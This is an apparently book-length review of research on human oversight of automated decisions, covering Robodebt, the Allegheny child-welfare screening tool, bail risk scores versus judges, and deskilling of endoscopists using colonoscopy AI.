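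The Commission said it was aware that a number of people with alleged Robodebts had died by suicide, but its careful wording does not attribute the deaths to the debts. Beach went further, referring to many documented cases in which a death was connected to a Robodebt. Under the new settlement, close relatives and partners can claim for psychiatric illness if they show that the debt materially contributed to the death. Suicide Prevention Australia's *Media statement Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says that the scheme worsened the risk factors for suicide. This is probably the safest general claim, since a suicide rarely has one cause. Osborne, in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*, quotes the Commission's finding that the deaths may have led to internal reviews of individual cases but never to a substantive review of the scheme.

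Robodebt became irreversible for many people because the department demanded large sums from people with little money and took years to admit the mistake. A false debt of a few hundred dollars, corrected within a week, would have been reversible. The department could have delayed the demands with little loss, because the supposed overpayments were already several years old. A few more weeks would have given employers time to send their records.

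### Would caseworkers have prevented it?

*The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) describes the scheme as a lesson in the dangers of replacing human judgement and notes that its basic method was illegal. These criticisms lead to different remedies. If the unlawful rule was the whole problem, a lawful rule would have been enough, without any human discretion. For example, software could have asked employers for fortnightly pay records and raised no debt without them.

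In the scheme's first version, which Services Australia lists as the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process", staff did by hand much of what the software did later. They also relied on the employer's total when nobody replied, so they could make the same mistake as the software. A legal duty to provide human review would not help much if the reviewer had to apply the same rule.

The test for a reviewer supports the same conclusion. The calculation here treats the 60% from the pilots as the share of wrong debts, although some of those people may have owed a smaller amount. If a correct debt is worth B to the public and a wrong one does harm L, an average debt is worth 0.4B − 0.6L. If L is more than two-thirds of B, this value is negative, and shutting the scheme down would have been better than stopping some of its debts at random.

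Even so, a caseworker with real authority could have prevented many of the debts. She could have seen from the file that a woman had reported losing her job in December, and then required the woman's employer to confirm the dates. If a letter was returned undelivered, she could have looked for another address. She could also have delayed collection from someone who was ill or desperate, circumstances that even a lawful rule might have missed.

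But she could not have changed the rule for everyone else, and telling her superiors might have achieved nothing. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* describes an employee who emailed the head of the department in February 2017 to warn that the department had dramatically changed how it assessed income and calculated debts. The scheme continued for more than two and a half years after that.

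The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, publication of the software's rules so that independent experts could examine them, and a body with power to audit automated systems. It did not recommend that a person approve every automated decision, but it wanted staff to consider each person's circumstances before starting to collect a debt, and to stop collecting during a dispute unless the law expressly allowed collection to continue. An auditor could find a faulty rule whose effects a caseworker sees only one file at a time, though the Ombudsman's experience suggests that the auditor would need independent access to the evidence. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better than they address the structural causes of such schemes.

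If the department had kept the old process, officers reviewing 20,000 files a year would have needed about 43 years to review the original 866,857 cases. Most discrepancies would have gone unexamined, and some people would have kept money they owed. It is unclear how much the public would have lost. The Commission noted that nobody knows how many of the debts the scheme recovered would have turned out to be too small to cover the cost of collecting them if they had been checked against payslips.

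## A child-abuse hotline: overriding a faulty risk score

Robodebt gave staff almost no chance to stop a false debt before it took effect, but staff at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, could reject their software's advice on any call. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that scores families reported to the hotline. A software fault made many of the scores wrong until February 2019. The staff didn't know this, so their decisions show how people respond to bad scores they haven't been warned about.

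*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) and *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) describe how the tool worked in those years.

1. A screener took the call and looked up the family in the county's records. This took about half an hour, including writing the report.
2. The tool estimated two chances for each child: that the county would place the child outside the home, and that someone would call about the child again. It used records of earlier child-welfare cases, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health.
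3. It converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the screener the highest score for any child in the case.
4. If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool marked the call as a "mandatory" investigation. A screener who still wanted to close the call needed a supervisor's approval.

Screeners did not always need a supervisor's approval to close a call with a high score on the screen. If a child scored 19 for a repeat call but 15 for placement, the screener saw 19 and could still close the call without approval. State law already required the county to investigate allegations of abuse, so the score mattered mainly for reports of neglect and other problems short of abuse.

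The supervisor rule also made it harder to leave a high-scoring family alone, but no harder to investigate a low-scoring one. By contrast, Georgia's death penalty law lets jurors depart from the rule only to spare someone.

### Permanent harm on both sides

If the county leaves a child with a violent parent, the child may be badly injured or killed. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that in California between 2014 and 2019, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. But an investigation can end with the county taking a child from her parents, and returning her two years later doesn't restore the time she lost with them.

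"Choose the reversible option" seems to mean investigating whenever there is doubt, because most investigations don't end in removal and an investigator who finds nothing can close the case. But the county can't investigate everyone, so an unnecessary visit to one family can mean that nobody visits another. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the county investigated about 45% of the calls they studied both before and after it adopted the tool, probably because it was already investigating as many as its resources allowed.

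An investigation is also harder to undo than it looks because it leaves a record, and the model uses a family's past contact with the agency to predict its future. A groundless investigation may therefore raise the family's score the next time someone calls.

Even a perfect estimate of risk would not be enough to decide which families to investigate. Suppose one child has a 30% chance of serious harm, but a social worker already sees the family every week, so an investigation would lower the chance only to 28%. Another child has a 10% chance, which an investigation would lower to 4%. The first child has the higher score, but investigating the second family would prevent three times as much harm.

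### Comparing the wrong scores with the right ones

The main fault was that the software often read zeros in place of a family's history, so a parent with several earlier cases could appear to have none. The county later recalculated the scores with the correct inputs, and De-Arteaga and colleagues compared these with the scores that screeners had seen up to December 2017. Some differences arose because facts had changed since the call, such as who the suspected abuser was, and were not errors.

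Screeners investigated families with the same displayed score at different rates depending on whether the score was right, so they were not simply following the number. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. The investigators who visited the families then offered services to more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

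The tool did influence screeners. Before the county adopted it, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified for mandatory investigation, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But when the software labeled an investigation mandatory, screeners and supervisors went ahead only 66% of the time. They stopped 43% of the investigations labeled by mistake and about a third of those labeled correctly.

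That difference is small by the test for a reviewer. In the demolition example, a reviewer had to stop wrong acts at least 1.5 times as often as right ones, and here the ratio is about 1.3. But the comparison is unfair to the screeners, because a correctly calculated score can still be a poor reason to investigate. Some of the overrides counted against them were probably good decisions.

### What the re-analysis changed

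*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a later and more careful analysis by the same researchers (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova), allowed for the month, the type of allegation and the individual screener. It counts cases differently, so its rates don't match the earlier ones. The displayed score was too low in 53% of the 10,946 calls and too high in 24%. Of the 2,849 calls that should have carried the mandatory label, 1,958 did not, so the supervisor rule was not triggered for 69% of the calls it was meant to cover.

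Screeners investigated those calls at about the same rate with or without the label. Most of the calls still had fairly high scores, which may have been enough to prompt an investigation. The supervisor rule may also have added little to what screeners would have done anyway.

The re-analysis found that the errors were not random. The erroneous zeros changed nothing for families with no history, so the scores that were too low probably belonged disproportionately to families with long records. Those families may have been in more danger than others with the same corrected score. A screener could have decided to investigate because of what she heard on the phone, without suspecting that the score was wrong. The study therefore can't show that screeners detected faulty scores, but it does show that they relied on other evidence, which protected many children whom the score would have missed.

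The evidence about false alarms is weaker in the re-analysis, which found only 41 calls with a mistaken mandatory label. Screeners investigated these more often than similar calls without the label, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' standard for statistical significance, but both suggest that the label may have led screeners to do some unnecessary investigations. Fogliato and colleagues describe this as a slight tendency towards automation bias. Screeners often investigated families whose scores were too low, for whatever reason, but these figures don't show that they were as ready to overrule a mistaken mandatory label.

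### Why screeners could correct the score

A person can improve on a system's decision if she has relevant information that the system lacks. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a screener handling a report that a father had recently been "using again". A model built on old records has no access to such recent information. Screeners could also open the county's database, which still held the correct history that the software had read as zero. They had the authority to act on what they found, although they sometimes needed a supervisor's agreement.

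The errors would have been much harder to correct if any one of these had been missing. A screener who saw only the score would have had no reason to doubt it, and one who saw the whole file but had to follow the score could not have acted on any doubts.

De-Arteaga and colleagues thought experience might also have helped, because many screeners had learned the job before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing 11 senior screeners, who had worked without the tool, with 16 who joined later and 49 temporary staff. The newer permanent staff followed the score more closely than the senior staff did. Each extra point raised the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points for the newer staff and 0.8 for the senior staff. But when the displayed score was too low, all three groups raised their rate of investigation by about 14 or 15 percentage points. This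 suggests that access to the call and the records mattered more than having worked without the tool. However, the newer staff still had senior colleagues to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show whether such skills would survive after those colleagues leave.

Discretion also made decisions less consistent. On similar calls with the average risk score of about 13, the newer permanent staff were roughly 6 percentage points less likely to investigate than the senior staff. Unless supervisors gave senior staff harder cases in ways the data don't show, a family's chance of being investigated depended partly on who took the call.

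The argument from missing information no longer applies once the tool has that information. If the tool used a language model to read call notes, screeners would lose part of their advantage. Reading the notes would not have helped with the zeros, though, unless something also compared the risk model's inputs with the database. Screeners could correct for the errors only one family at a time, and the fault stayed in the software for more than two years. If the county had looked for patterns in the overrides, it might have noticed that screeners kept investigating low-scoring families with long histories.

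### Race and income

Some studies have found that judges' overrides widened racial gaps in bail decisions. At the hotline, the gap between Black children and others was about the same before and after the county adopted the tool. Fogliato and colleagues also calculated whom the county would have investigated if it had chosen the same number of cases solely by highest score.

| Share of calls investigated | Before the tool | Screeners with the tool | Tool alone |
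|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighbourhood | 61% | 57% | 54% |

Screeners kept the racial gap at 9 points, whereas the tool alone would have produced a gap of 15. They also kept the gap between neighbourhoods much smaller than the tool would have. They did this by giving weight to other facts, which varied less between groups than the scores did, and not by ignoring the score more often for one group.

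These figures have two limitations. A smaller gap is fairer only if the children's needs differ less than their scores do, and the data can't show whether that is true. The calculation for the tool alone also used the faulty scores. Cheng and Chouldechova found that the fault was more likely to overstate the risk to white children than to Black children, so a working tool might have produced a wider gap.

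The fault also made screeners look more biased than they were. Among calls with the same displayed score, the investigation rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for calls about Black children, but the difference almost disappeared once Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for the scoring errors. After the repair, a gap of 5.5 percentage points fell to less than one when they accounted for the allegations and other features of the call. They caution that the historical records behind the scores can reflect racial bias, in which case this method would understate the effect of race.

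### A randomised trial in Colorado

This evidence doesn't show whether children were safer. Grimon and Mills tested that directly with a similar tool in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which families to investigate. In a trial covering 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly chose whether a team could see a household's scores. Teams could ignore the score, and they consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

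Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, also fell slightly. The teams investigated no more families than before but chose them better. Their notes suggest that with the family's history summarised in one number, they spent more of the discussion on recent changes.

This is the best evidence that such a tool can help, but it comes from a single trial, and the result for the combined index barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). Only about 4% of the children were Black, so the trial provides little evidence about race. It compared teams with and without the score but did not test the algorithm alone, because letting it decide was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm alone, or a rule forcing teams to investigate high scores,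 would have done worse than teams free to disagree. That estimate depends on statistical modelling, whereas the trial directly measured the benefit of showing teams the score.

### What caseworkers said when they disagreed

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of caseworkers discussing 207 reports in Douglas County, also in Colorado. Teams could see a score for only some of the reports, and they looked at it after their first discussion. The score changed just two decisions. In one, the team had planned to close a report of physical abuse for lack of information, but a score of 16 led a member to argue that the uncertainty was a reason to investigate.

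Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and found the middle ones useless. One described a 12 as "a very neutral number". When a score surprised them, they usually explained why the tool must be wrong. Some of their reasons were good, such as that the tool did not account for the child's injury in the current report, or that a social worker was already helping the family. In other cases they were guessing, because few of them knew how the tool calculated its scores.

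Eiermann and colleagues never saw caseworkers question a score that matched their own view. This is a concern for anyone who relies on human review, because caseworkers who look for faults only in scores they disagree with will reject some correct scores and accept some wrong ones. The transcripts can't show how often caseworkers made these mistakes, since they don't include what later happened to the children. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them.

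Timing may partly explain the difference between the two Colorado counties. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, teams saw the score before they deliberated, so it could direct their attention. In Douglas County, teams had usually formed an opinion before they saw the score. Showing the score late protects a team's independent judgement, but it also makes the score easier to dismiss. No one has compared the two arrangements directly.

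### The critics' case

The main criticism is that a model trained on an agency's past decisions may repeat the agency's mistakes. The tool predicts whether the county will remove a child, which is different from whether someone will abuse her. If caseworkers once removed children from poor families too readily, the model would learn to give such families high scores. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* argues that this gives caseworkers' biased opinions "a veneer of standardization". Fogliato and colleagues cite a similar warning by Virginia Eubanks, whose 2018 book *Automating Inequality* criticises the use of such tools on the poor.

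Critics also worry that seeking government help could count against a parent later, because the Allegheny tool draws on records of public benefits and behavioural health services. De-Arteaga and colleagues recognised this concern. They found no link between neighbourhood poverty and the rate of investigation among the highest-risk calls, but this doesn't resolve it, because the scores themselves may already be too high for poor families.

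Using hospital records, Grimon and Mills found that children with higher scores in the Colorado county they studied later suffered more of the injuries and other harms associated with maltreatment. Those scores were therefore predicting more than the agency's own behaviour, but they could still overstate the risk to some families.

*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) examined more than a million investigations in 121 counties. After agencies adopted tools of this kind, they confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children but more often among poorer children. The agencies may have found more real abuse in poor families or watched those families more closely.

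The county has since changed the tool to predict only removal. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), its Department of Human Services explains that it dropped repeat calls because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The change addresses one weakness, since people may call repeatedly about a family for bad reasons, but it makes every score depend on which children the county removed in the past. Overrides offer limited protection against any bias in those decisions, because the screeners work for the same agency and may share it.

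## Bail decisions: how often judges improve on the algorithm

Screeners at the Allegheny hotline made up for many faulty scores by using facts the scores left out. Bail judges also know things the algorithm doesn't use, but in one large American city most of them made worse decisions than the algorithm would have made alone. That result is the strongest evidence against giving officials broad discretion over an automated system.

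### What a bail judge decides

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. She can release him on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins or drug treatment, require money bail, or detain him. The law requires her to choose the least restrictive option that will bring him back to court and protect the public.

Police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White in August 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which he couldn't pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). A later hearing can lower a defendant's bail but can't give back the days he has spent in jail. He can lose his job after even a few days. People in jail are also more likely to plead guilty, so a bad bail decision can lead to a conviction. Release does permanent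 harm if the defendant injures or kills someone. A missed court date is usually easier to fix, but risk scores and the studies of them often count both violence and missed court dates as "pretrial misconduct".

The risk scores are mostly simple. In 2011, Kentucky's was based on twelve yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points. A new charge while an earlier case was pending added 7 points, and having no verified local address for the past year added 2. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high.

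A risk score ranks defendants, but it doesn't determine how many of them a court should release. Kentucky's legislature made that choice in June 2011, when it recommended no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. That covered 90% of cases, although judges had been setting no money bail in only 32%. Albright (2025) calculates in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a cut-off of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched what judges were already doing.

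### Measuring mistakes that nobody sees

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges in a mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies* has the same main results. The city's algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining defendants who scored 6 for new arrest, about 16% of cases. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason. They detained 12% of the people the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of the people it recommended detaining.

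To check those overrides, the researchers needed to know what detained defendants would have done if released, which nobody observed. They estimated this using the court's rota, which assigned defendants to whichever judge was on shift. Each judge therefore saw roughly the same mix of people, but some released far more of them than others. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone, so their results show roughly what would happen if every judge did. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate of each judge's defendants against the judge's release rate and extended the line to a release rate of 100%, which gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants.

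They repeated the calculation for defendants below each cut-off on the algorithm's score. For the 84.5% whom the algorithm recommended releasing, the estimate was 13.8%.

A judge might override the algorithm because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, not because she disagrees about who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 84.5% of defendants, and 16% of those released miss court or are arrested again. If the algorithm had released the same number, choosing those with the lowest risk scores, the figure would have been 13.8%. Since both release the same number of people, the 2.2-point difference must come from the judge's worse choice of whom to release, not from her leniency.

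### How the judges did

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates, an increase of 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release.

The 90% figure is fairly solid. It stayed between 87% and 95% when the researchers changed how they filled in the missing outcomes, weighted offences by their social cost, or compared the judges with a more sophisticated algorithm. The figure of nearly 70% is much less certain. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be from about 42% to 97%.

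The comparison with chance seems less strange given who stayed in jail. Of the people the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, more than the 14.7% estimated for all defendants. If both figures are right, the 17% who stayed in jail would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9%, so on average the judges jailed safer people than they released.

Angelova and colleagues point out that the city could have released everyone and had a lower misconduct rate. They estimate that this would have freed about 1,950 more people a year and produced $58 million in earnings and government benefits. The number of offences could still have risen, however. If 9% of those 1,950 people had committed misconduct, the city would have had about 170 more cases a year. Keeping release rates the same and letting the algorithm choose whom to release would have prevented about 300 offences a year, which the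 researchers value at $2.8 million.

Discretion also made treatment less equal. The strictest judges released just over 70% of defendants and the most lenient over 95%, though their defendants were similar. Defendants assigned to one of the strictest judges were roughly six times as likely to stay in jail as those assigned to one of the most lenient.

Individual judges were inconsistent too. The researchers trained a model to predict the judges' release decisions and found that the weaker judges would have done better if they had always followed their own habits. Their misconduct rate was 3.5 points above the algorithm's. Their habits explained only about 1 point of that gap, and most of the rest came from decisions that departed from those habits. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of this research, describes the same pattern in a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues,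 in which a model trained to imitate judges reduced crime more than the judges did.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges, and for people with similar scores and criminal records. The two groups differed in how they used facts outside the score. Weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people for whom a court officer had noted an aggravating factor such as a threat to a victim, although these facts did predict misconduct.

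Weaker judges also released fewer defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a killing or another serious violent offence while awaiting trial. Usually a different judge had released that person. Over their next four shifts, weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer of the unrelated defendants who came before them, while the better judges' release rates barely changed. Across all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for white defendants. Misconduct among released defendants did not fall noticeably, so the extra detentions seem to have achieved little.

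Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm set money bail less often than other judges and more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the more accurate ones said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and ability to pay, and less to race. Only about a third of all the judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants equally likely to commit misconduct, but the more accurate judges were more likely to be in that third.

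Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. They counted a judge as better than the algorithm if the probability that she did worse was below 90%, so the group probably includes some judges who did worse. It's also unclear whether the better judges were all better at predicting misconduct. If drug treatment reduces misconduct, a judge who orders it will see less misconduct among her defendants even if she predicts no better than her colleagues. The two groups did not differ in experience or legal training, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

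### Where the score did worse

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that dozens of American jurisdictions use. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that showing the score to the judge did not significantly improve decisions. Following the score automatically would have produced more errors than leaving the judge to decide alone, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved if released without bail.

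The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different things. Without seeing the PSA, the Dane County judge required cash bail in about 25% of cases, whereas the PSA would have recommended it in about 37%. Some of the PSA's extra errors may come from this stricter cut-off rather than from a worse ranking of defendants, and the county could change the cut-off while keeping the ranking. Angelova and colleagues compared judge and algorithm at the same release rate, so they tested only the ranking. The Wisconsin trial tested the recommendation the judge received, which matters more to a county deciding whether to follow it.

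Judges in Utah were stricter than the algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 53% of the cases where judges did not see the PSA, they set cash bail although it would have recommended release without cash bail. Seeing the PSA reduced that share to 46%. Whether overrides jail more or fewer people therefore depends on the place, and one city's result can't show that algorithms make better decisions than judges everywhere.

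### Fear of blame

People can see a judge's mistake when a defendant she releases misbehaves, but not when she jails one who would have behaved, because he never gets the chance to show it. Albright argues that a recommendation to release changes the judge's incentives by shifting some of the blame for a bad release to whoever wrote the recommendation.

Suppose a judge weighs the blame for misconduct by someone she released at 100 and the criticism for jailing someone at 10. If half the people given money bail can't pay it and are jailed, she expects criticism of 5 on average for setting it, so she sets it whenever she thinks the chance of misconduct is above 5%. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, her threshold rises to 10%. She then releases without money bail the defendants whose risk she puts between 5% and 10%, though she thinks they are as risky as before.

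Kentucky's 2011 law made it possible to test whether a recommendation does more than convey information. Court officers could already tell judges a defendant's risk level by telephone, and the way they calculated it stayed the same, so a recommendation that only conveyed information should have changed little. Decisions not to require money rose by about half for low- and moderate-risk defendants compared with high-risk ones, who received no recommendation. Judges seem to have ignored the risk level in about a fifth of cases before the law required them to consider it, which explains some of the rise. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased these decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. Decisions not to require money also became more common for people with minor charges and no risk factors, although judges learned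 nothing new from their scores.

The results fit the theory about blame but don't prove it, because a judge might also follow a recommendation out of respect for the legislature or to avoid the effort of disagreeing. That effort was small, though, since a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the officer on the telephone.

Recommendations to detain can push judges toward detention. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. Elections seem to add to this pressure. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards.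 Misconduct by defendants changed little. Only 17 of the 55 judges in the sample faced re-election, but the pattern suggests that some people were jailed because their hearings fell just before an election.

### How far the result reaches

In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, so the study doesn't test the kind of mercy a capital jury can show. It treats a day in jail as equally harmful to everyone, so a judge who released a slightly riskier woman to keep her from losing her home would look like a poor predictor. Like the hotline's scores, bail scores don't show whether intervening would help, as Imai and colleagues point out. Cash bail could make some defendants more likely to offend.

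The study also provides little evidence about rare disasters. The result held when the researchers counted only violent offences, but when they weighted offences by social cost, they gave every offence in a category the cost of the least harmful one, so a murder counted the same as an assault. A judge who made many small mistakes but prevented one killing would get no special credit. The bail algorithm was working normally, whereas the hotline's screeners were most useful when their score was broken.

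These judges also had little chance to learn anything unexpected. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and the public defender offered little information. Judges who questioned defendants properly might do better, or might only collect more misleading impressions.

### Who should be able to override

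Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on overrides suits every judge. One option is to let only judges with good records override the algorithm. A judge's record does help predict her later performance. Judges who were 1 point worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases were, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half. But the researchers warn that their estimates for individual judges are too noisy to rely on. Suppose 6 of 60 judges beat the algorithm, and a test classifies four in five judges correctly. It would approve about 5 of the 6 good judges and 11 of the 54 others, so most of the approved judges would be worse than the algorithm. New judges would also have no record, and no judge could build one without being allowed to override.

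Selective discretion would also be unfair to defendants. One judge could release someone with an unusual case, while another would have no power to consider it. The second judge could refer the case to the first, but the defendant might have to wait in jail.

Courts could instead require judges to justify each override with a relevant fact that the score leaves out. Kentucky's two-word reasons would not meet this requirement. But the files in Angelova's city contain more reasons for detention than for release. Court officers recommended overriding the algorithm in about 8% of cases, nearly always to detain. A defendant would have trouble supplying a reason for leniency if nobody had recorded their steady job or sick child. Judges can also use the score itself as an excuse. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that judges in criminal courts cited scores selectively to justify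 punitive decisions.

Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges which of the people they released later committed misconduct. This feedback alone could make judges' decisions worse, because it shows them only their lenient mistakes, and weaker judges already overreact to other people's crimes. They might keep a defendant in jail because of what the previous one did. Feedback would be fairer if it also included the people who behaved well after release, and estimates of how many detained people would have done the same.

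A court could also limit particular kinds of override. Rambachan, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that an algorithm improved results when it replaced judges only where they made systematic mistakes. The benefit of replacing them everywhere was less clear. In the city Angelova studied, for example, a judge might need a documented threat or similar warning to detain someone the algorithm would release. The better judges paid attention to such warnings, and the rule would stop detentions based on a missing telephone number. However, a warning often rests on an officer's impression of who seems dangerous, which may be biased, and a victim whose danger nobody recorded would lose the judge's protection. If judges could still release high-risk defendants freely, they could also be more lenient to white defendants than to Black ones, much as Georgia's juries were more lenient to people who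 killed Black victims.

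## Doctors working with AI: whether the ability to overrule it lasts

A court that stops its judges from overriding an algorithm can restore that power by changing a rule. That helps only if the judges can still assess a defendant without the algorithm's score. Researchers have studied this problem most directly in medicine, where a hospital can switch an AI system off and measure how well its doctors perform without it.

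Much of the evidence comes from colonoscopy. A specialist called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software analyzes the same video and marks anything that looks like a growth. A missed adenoma may have become cancer by the time anyone finds it.

### Detection rates in four Polish clinics

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. As part of a trial, the centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the doctors still worked without it on some days. The researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

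Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, so they may have mostly missed less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas are uncommon, so the study could easily have missed a change in how many the doctors found.

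The study was observational, and other causes may have contributed to the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which could be partly due to chance, because unusually high figures tend to drop back.

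On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before the doctors had any AI, although that difference could be chance. This is also puzzling, because an earlier randomised trial of the same device had found that it raised detection by about a fifth. Perhaps the doctors' own detection had fallen so far that the AI only partly made up for it. Or perhaps the heavier workload or a different mix of patients lowered detection on days with and without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

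### What happened when Norwegian clinics removed the AI

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in Norway. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

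| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group performed significantly worse after losing it than before getting it. The apparent lasting gain among the less experienced doctors disappeared when the researchers accounted for differences between doctors.

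The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline in performance may fade once they stop using AI. If so, a hospital could reverse its decision to automate, though its doctors might do worse for a while.

The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss of skill. It did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and the loss in the Polish study may have been in detecting small growths. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Less experienced doctors also tend to improve with time, which could hide a loss of skill. Such improvement could also have hidden a loss in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in unaided detection after its doctors began using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review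 of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

### Doctors who kept the skill but did not use it

A doctor can also fail to overrule an AI system while still being able to do the task without it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. All of them read that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but the researchers set its answers by hand so that it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

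The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, though 18 said so when the researchers asked directly whether it had changed.

Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and this did not help. In the last block, they got 52% right, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Designers often recommend having doctors answer first because a doctor who has already committed to an answer should be less likely to copy a wrong one.

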